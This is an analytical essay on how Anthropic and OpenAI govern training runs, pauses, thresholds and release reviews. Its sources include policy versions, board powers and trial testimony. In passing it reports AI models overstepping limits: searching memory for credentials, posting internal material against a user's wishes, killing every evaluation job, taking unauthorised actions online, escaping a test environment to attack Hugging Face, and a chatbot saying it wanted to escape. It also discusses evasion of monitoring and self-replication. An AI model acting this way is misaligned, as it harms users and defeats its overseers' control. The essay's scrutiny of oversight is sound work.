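Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share prospectus amendment of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

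The determination probably meets one of the two conditions in the table's first row. The other is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the public evidence, Anthropic could therefore cross its most important threshold without being obliged to delay.

### Who decides and who is informed

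| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Risk Report is adequate, and what development or deployment follows | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards |
| The same, when the case depends heavily on risks that competitors already pose | Board and Trust must also approve | |
| Who reviews a report from outside | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Board is consulted |
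| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Trust is consulted |

In the second row, the board and the Trust have a veto. It applies when Anthropic relies on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. The policy does not specify who judges whether that argument plays a "major role" in a decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so the officer may have a large influence on whether the veto applies.

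Version 3.2, dated 29 April, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also gave the Trust a right to regular briefings on subjects including model training. The Trust still cannot order a pause. Unless the Trust requests an outside review, Anthropic must commission one only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

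Internal checks became looser in two ways. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report, but version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic solicit comprehensive internal feedback. Staff with regular clearance could originally read the full report. Since July, Anthropic has had to show it to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. It also began to require public disclosure of every redaction.

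As in version 2.0, the officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy does not require staff to bring each new training run to the officer.

Employees who believe Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. The recipients include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic must investigate, update the board every quarter, and notify it promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Telling the public is optional. In March 2026 the company published an updated procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

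This channel is more detailed than the one in version 2.0, but there are now fewer rules that a training decision could break. An employee who thought a run was starting too early would have to show, for example, that Anthropic had misapplied Appendix A or had departed from the safeguards in its Risk Report without disclosing the change.

### Reviews before internal use

Version 3.4 does not require a run to pass a review before it starts or before RL training begins. The reviews Anthropic has described come later, before internal deployment. The first known example was for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for it and kept the first usable version away from internal agent tools such as Claude Code during that review.

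According to the same wiki, the model's misbehaviour included searching the memory of running programs for credentials, posting internal material publicly against a user's wishes, and taking down every evaluation job when asked to end one. A day is long enough for a prepared set of tests but may be too short to reveal behaviour that appears only in long or unusual tasks.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on review before internal deployment, monitoring during training, and sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers checks on RL environments and training data. Such checks can catch problems during a run, but they are different from a person's approval to start it.

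In August, Anthropic held that it did not need to slow down broadly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and saw signs that models were speeding up AI research. Anthropic said it had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for trusted partners. Keeping a model from the public does not by itself limit its training or its use by staff.

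The higher risk estimate followed several security incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which its models gained access to real computer systems while being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. In a fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic blamed operational security failures and its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

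The August report also disclosed failures in Anthropic's own processes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report. Mowshowitz's list of failures includes training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and failing to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Few companies publish such things about themselves, and the duty to revisit earlier reports makes them harder to hide. But readers learned of these failures only after the training and internal use had taken place.

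Outside scrutiny of the August report was limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR and called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the terms were weaker than the policy's terms for a required review, which let outsiders publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. METR expected different terms in future because Anthropic had by then announced broader access for independent evaluators.

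### The run that Anthropic delayed

A month after the August report, the chief executive took a different position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

Some critics wanted more than a slower pace. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest.

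On 30 November, Amodei announced the clearest known case of Anthropic delaying the start of a training run for safety. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan adds that the company could extend it if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

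Press accounts differ on which decision this was. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and Nolan's headline also refers to release. Amodei's passage is about the start of pretraining. Starting later normally delays the release too, but Anthropic could withhold a finished model without delaying the next run.

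The delay comes earlier in a model's life than the old pause rule, which mainly applied to runs already under way. It also leaves Anthropic less accountable, because Amodei's announcement included no test that the company must pass in January and no person who must approve the start. Under the old policy, Anthropic at least had to measure itself against a published standard.

The cost is hard to judge from outside. Leaving the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example idle for six weeks would cost about $138 million, but Anthropic can use the chips for other work. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain assumed earlier, the delayed run can also use methods about 13% more efficient. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied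 that such a public statement would invite whistleblowers if it were a cover. Neither had evidence of how Anthropic was using the cluster. A schedule or record of chip use from before the decision would be stronger evidence than either comment.

Anthropic also announced a trial rule for internal use. It will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models' capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is much longer than the 24 hours for Mythos Preview but covers a narrower kind of use. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, and to require risk assessments for internal training runs. The assessment requirement would fill a gap in Anthropic's own policy.

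### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main argument against a binding pause is that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The careful developer also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

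Anthropic gave two further reasons when it announced the new policy. First, some safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible without government help. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". Second, tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot confidently claim they are safe, but the results do not prove they are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

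Version 2.0 already had an exception for careless competitors, so competition alone does not explain the rewrite. Under the old policy, pausing was the default and Anthropic had to justify any exception. Appendix A makes continuing the default, and a delay requires strong or clear evidence about companies whose work Anthropic cannot fully see.

The measurement problem is a better reason for change, but not clearly a reason for this particular change. Version 2.0 dealt with uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous when staff could not show otherwise, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 on that basis. When Anthropic instead makes overall judgments such as "low" and "very low", risk can rise from one report to the next without the company ever having to make a decision.

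Williams and Freund of GovAI, who had already thought a real pause unlikely, give some reason to think the rewrite removed little practical protection. But Anthropic credits the old policy with making it build better safeguards, and a company may prepare for a deadline even if it never expects to miss it. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will have the same effect, but the company sets the Roadmap's goals itself and faces no fixed penalty for missing them.

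The argument also depends on how long a pause lasts. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping for good would then lower the chance by 20 points. But if a short delay raised Anthropic's figure to 82%, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead to a competitor stayed below about 9% (2 ÷ 22). The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why an argument against Anthropic stopping on its own does not rule out six weeks of extra safety work.

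They also treat the competitors' behaviour as fixed, which critics dispute. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some of them arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can draw others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build more powerful AI, and considers even its best practices badly inadequate. A company in second place could also set an example.

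In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead speeds up the field and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, but he says it works better for the leader. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does so, but not always. The six-week delay supports Amodei's claim if it was as costly as he says.

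Anthropic would prefer a pause that binds everyone. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. A shared pause would need verification, and Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever kept going could take the lead (quoted in Quartz, 2026). These problems are a serious obstacle to an international agreement, but less of an obstacle to a short delay that a company chooses for itself.

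Amodei still says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Version 3.4 of its policy does not specify what evidence would lead to that conclusion.

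## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and who applies it

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that "it may be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems". It has since published two versions of its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, and neither requires such a review. Both versions deal mainly with release and provide for halting training only when a model becomes extremely dangerous. The chief executive makes the decisions, which the board can reverse.

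### What became of independent review

In its 2023 essay, OpenAI was already firmer about release than about training. It said companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, but that review before training might matter "at some point", and it named no reviewer, date or size of run. It also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. OpenAI wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a run, and it thought major governments should have insight into runs above a certain scale.

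*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a sceptical Astral Codex Ten post, compared OpenAI's essay to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison fits the passage on training well, because nobody can show that OpenAI broke a promise to act "at some point".

OpenAI's commitments to outside checks have weakened over time. In its first *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) promised that qualified independent third parties would audit its safety evaluations. The company also planned to run evaluations before and during training, so an audit could have covered a run in progress. Under the second version (OpenAI, 2025), outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testing is available. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for regulators in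 May 2026, says only that the company "may" ask outside experts for input.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The proposal concerns continuing a run and does not by itself bring in an outside reviewer. At the time, OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn the idea into rules.

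On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future* that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). As in Pachocki's proposal, the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would lie or how a developer would pass. Of OpenAI's publications since 2023, this comes closest to the original idea, because a shared threshold could prevent a run from starting. However, the proposal is addressed to the industry, and OpenAI's requests to governments still mostly concern release. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks them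 to strengthen public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments.

### The conditions for training

The December 2023 framework had staff rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each area twice. The pre-mitigation score covered the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form OpenAI knew how to produce, and the post-mitigation score covered the model with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below. It could develop the model further if that score was high or below, so a model rated high could continue training but could not be released.

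In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels. A High model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The tracked areas are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

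| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | No approval rule; evaluations before training | No approval rule |
| Continuing to train a High model | Allowed, with security hardened against theft | Allowed, with security at the High standard |
| Continuing to train a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the risk down to high, with dependable evidence that the model will not start critical-risk tasks unprompted | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; safeguards must then sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
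| Testing during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | At a checkpoint OpenAI selects, if its forecasts point to severe risk before release |
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring the risk down to medium | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk |

Under either version of the framework, OpenAI may start training a model that it expects to become Critical. In 2023 it promised to have safeguards ready by the time such a model reached that level, so it could build them during training, much as Anthropic could under its first policy. The 2025 version requires extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, whether or not it plans a release. This discourages OpenAI from starting unprepared, but nobody has to certify that the safeguards exist before training begins.

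The requirement to "halt further development" is the strongest rule on training in either version, but its wording is ambiguous. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified a Critical standard, which it could do by writing a document. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the more natural reading is that OpenAI must also implement those safeguards before resuming.

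OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the revision was under way. But when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its model Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 framework and described the safeguards for Critical models in the announcement itself. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revised framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the company does not appear to have published one since.

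### Changes to the thresholds

OpenAI also changed which abilities would stop development. In 2023 it rated a model's autonomy Critical if the model could copy itself past OpenAI's security, or survive and replicate outside with minimal human instruction. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of "Research Categories", areas it studies without setting thresholds, because it considered the threat models too immature. A model's ability to escape and spread no longer triggers a halt by itself. OpenAI's planned response to such a model is to make replication a tracked category, which would then need its own thresholds.

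The 2025 version still treats automated AI research as a reason to halt. It rates a model as Critical if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could train about three new generations (13 weeks ÷ 4) before meeting the pace test. OpenAI calls the pace test a lagging indicator and relies on the research-scientist test for earlier warning, but that test has no numerical threshold.

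OpenAI made its cybersecurity threshold easier to reach in 2025. The 2023 definition included a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without human help, which few models would ever have been able to do. OpenAI changed "all software projects" to many well-defended critical systems, so the halt rule is now more likely to apply.

### Tests during a run

OpenAI's 2023 testing rule was tighter than Anthropic's. In the earlier example, a model reaches 6.7 times its predecessor's effective compute in 9.6 weeks. If staff count each doubling from the last model they tested, evaluations fall due after 2.9 weeks and again after 5.7 weeks. Anthropic's fourfold rule would have required only the later one. OpenAI dropped the compute trigger in its 2025 version. Under that version, staff test every covered model before deployment, and they test a checkpoint earlier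 only if forecasts and threat models justify it.

OpenAI's list of changes for the 2025 version does not mention the dropped interval. Elsewhere in the document, the company observes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, which may be why it dropped the interval. A model could then become much more dangerous during RL training without doubling its effective compute. This is a good reason to add a test at the start of RL training or partway through it, but a weaker reason to remove the compute trigger, which had guaranteed some tests during a long pretraining run. The 2023 version also had a trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs, which might have applied to these advances in reasoning.

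### The clause on competitors

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer is less careful. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
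- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the update, linked the update to growing commercial pressure to deploy models quickly and noted accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards. The clause also applies before release, because Critical models need safeguards during development. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, cite a competitor's behaviour to continue a training run with weaker safeguards.

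The public acknowledgement does constrain OpenAI, since outsiders would at least know that it had lowered its standard. The comparison with the competitor constrains it much less, because a company with almost no safeguards is easy to surpass. If several developers adopted similar clauses, each could settle for safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk is meant to address this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and once one dangerous model is widely available, any company can argue that a similar model adds little risk.

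When OpenAI's advisers assess the safeguards for a deployment in the ordinary approval process, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A less careful rival can therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally invokes the clause, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to announce an adjustment.

### Who advises, decides and can overrule

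The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's task as advising leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Before a covered deployment, the group reads a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results. If the model may have crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which explains how OpenAI plans to prevent severe harm and what risk remains. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

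The group cannot block a decision. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. To stay on after that term, an adviser who objects to a launch must therefore be reappointed by leaders who may want the launch to go ahead. In 2023 OpenAI said leadership would consult the board on these appointments, but the 2025 version of the framework does not include that commitment.

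Only the board has a veto under the framework. It can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The board may have less information than it did under the 2023 version, which entitled it to a monthly risk report and to relevant documents without having to ask. OpenAI dropped both provisions in 2025 but kept two others, "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports.

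Press reports give the committee a stronger position. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, states that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, which OpenAI had deployed in early September. This implies the committee cleared Astra, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a decision or a vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee attached conditions. The account is compatible with the framework if the board has delegated its veto to the committee.

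| Body | Power | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Reviews each covered deployment, including some internal agents | Can request deeper tests of models near Critical; need not review each run |
| Chief executive or delegate | Decides | Makes the go/no-go decision | Makes the decision, with no set review before launch |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees | Reviews decisions; has the final say, according to Sizov | Can review decisions, but staff need not submit runs to it |
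| Board | Can overrule | Can reverse a decision | Can reverse a decision |

OpenAI did not limit the kind of decision its board can reverse, so on paper the board's veto covers training as well as release. But the veto is useful only if the board learns of a decision in time. A training run can begin without the date, two reports and recommendation that accompany a release, and the board could learn of it weeks after it starts. The executive vetoes over RL runs that OpenAI described in September 2026 come from separate rules.

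Employees can ask for a summary of test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. But an employee worried about a planned run would have little to cite unless the model had already reached High or Critical, or OpenAI expected it to become Critical.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers smaller disasters, and counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss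 of control to the risks OpenAI assesses.

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each risk except manipulation. Tier 3 for cyberattacks is almost identical to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI attaches no specific consequences to the tiers, so reaching Tier 3 does not in itself require the company to stop developing a model.

The provision of the Preparedness Framework most relevant to training allows OpenAI to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if its remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that would change, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. This is closer to a decision to continue training than the framework's ordinary procedure is, but OpenAI does not name the person who gives the approval. If the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI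 must not deploy the model until better safeguards reduce the risk, but the framework does not say that training must stop.

OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight. If staff used an unreleased model that could both evade monitoring and help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework could cover the evasion risk, but it does not clearly extend the assessment to the weapons risk while the model stays inside the company. The assessments do not cover a model that is still in training and has not been deployed, although OpenAI separately promises to protect unreleased weights with encryption, access controls and monitoring.

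The Preparedness Framework also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so it also covers work done before a model is deployed.

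OpenAI must present material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It must publish the changes within 30 days. These rules do not require anyone to present a particular training run to the committee or the board.

### Changes of staff and structure in 2026

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper found that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock-market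 listing.

OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, different leaders handle different risks, so the dispute is over whether a Preparedness team still exists as a unit.

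OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework assigned the Preparedness team to run evaluations, forecast risks, and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. The 2025 version assigns it no duties by name, so OpenAI could disband the team without breaking the policy.

Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks. The concern is reasonable because the risks interact. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the monitoring and sandboxes that its other safeguards depend on. A shared head of safety and the Safety Advisory Group can still combine the separate assessments. Forecasting, which matters most to a launch decision, is harder to divide because a new model's abilities may grow in several areas at once.

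In September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback while at OpenAI, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter leads the committee. Sizov noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's security incidents.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results it can verify.

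The appointment gave the committee a member whose main concern is how companies train their models, but it did not change the committee's written powers. The framework still did not require OpenAI's staff to bring a run to the committee before starting it. Christiano also pointed to OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The 2025 framework classifies a model with that ability as Critical and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

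## Release reviews reported as skipped or rushed

The best-documented failures of safety review at AI companies concern release. A release has a public date, involves many employees and puts the model in front of outsiders, so someone usually sees when a check is skipped or rushed. Far fewer people see the start of a training run. The same executives approve training, so release cases can show how they behave when a safety check threatens a schedule. But most of these cases happened at OpenAI, which at the time had no published rule requiring a review before training, so they cannot show that anyone skipped one. The pressures also differ, because a late release disappoints customers and investors who may already expect the product, whereas a late start to a training run frees its chips for other teams.

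Some of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers called the main critics. Musk also had a commercial interest in the result because, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* pointed out, a victory could have hindered a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

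### The joint Deployment Safety Board

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in its response to the UK AI Safety Summit. A model that reached a capability threshold set by the two companies needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a partner's product. Reviewers tried to discover what the model could do, and they examined GPT-4 among other models.

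Microsoft's description gave the Deployment Safety Board no role in starting or continuing a training run. It also did not specify who decided whether a model had reached a threshold that required a review.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Under the procedure Microsoft described, GPT-4 needed a review before Microsoft added it to its search engine, Bing. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of the model through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation dated this test in India to 2022. According to a summary of the investigation in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the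 test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

OpenAI's directors learned about "the breach" in India by accident, when an employee asked one of them, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about it as she left a board meeting in December 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes a passage in which Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, recalled that the lapse was "kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's earlier reporting, also reports that Altman failed to tell the board.

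Microsoft's account of its testing in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". Madhyamam reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied to The New York Times that the company had tested GPT-4 in India, and that the company later confirmed it had. The 2023 statement could still be accurate, since the trial could have begun with older models and later moved to GPT-4.

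Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained during the tests, on 23 November 2022, about hostile replies from "Sydney", Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. About three months later, the same chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. It is not clear which model wrote the replies in India, but a review before deployment would have been a chance to find such behaviour.

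Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents early so that people would follow the process reliably when models became more powerful. Mowshowitz thinks the episode also had a lasting effect on training, because later models' training data included writing about Sydney. That is plausible, but the chatbot's much more famous launch in February 2023 probably prompted most of that writing.

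It remains unclear who was responsible for the test. If OpenAI did advise against it, Microsoft bears most of the blame for the missing review. But that would not explain why OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee's passing remark.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

At the same December meeting, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and learned that the safety board had approved only one. Of the other two, one let users fine-tune the model and one deployed it as a personal assistant. This shows that the directors could not rely on Altman's summary of what reviewers had decided, though it does not prove that OpenAI released either feature without a review.

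A similar disagreement arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described it in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

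Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, had made the same allegation in a 2023 memo to the independent directors. The memo adds little independent support. When lawyers questioned him in October 2025, he said he had got the story and the screenshots from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said the experience had taught him how important firsthand knowledge was.

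Murati had firsthand knowledge of her own conversations, and Kwon told her on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". But she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", meaning that he had undermined her work. Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her documents "mostly confuse her own story" about his dismissal. An OpenAI representative said the Turbo matter was "not a big deal".

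According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified at the trial that Altman had cited the supposed legal advice before GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India. This contradicts the other accounts, which treat the legal advice claim and the Indian test as separate events. The test took place about a year before OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, so either McCauley's testimony or the article probably combines the two by mistake.

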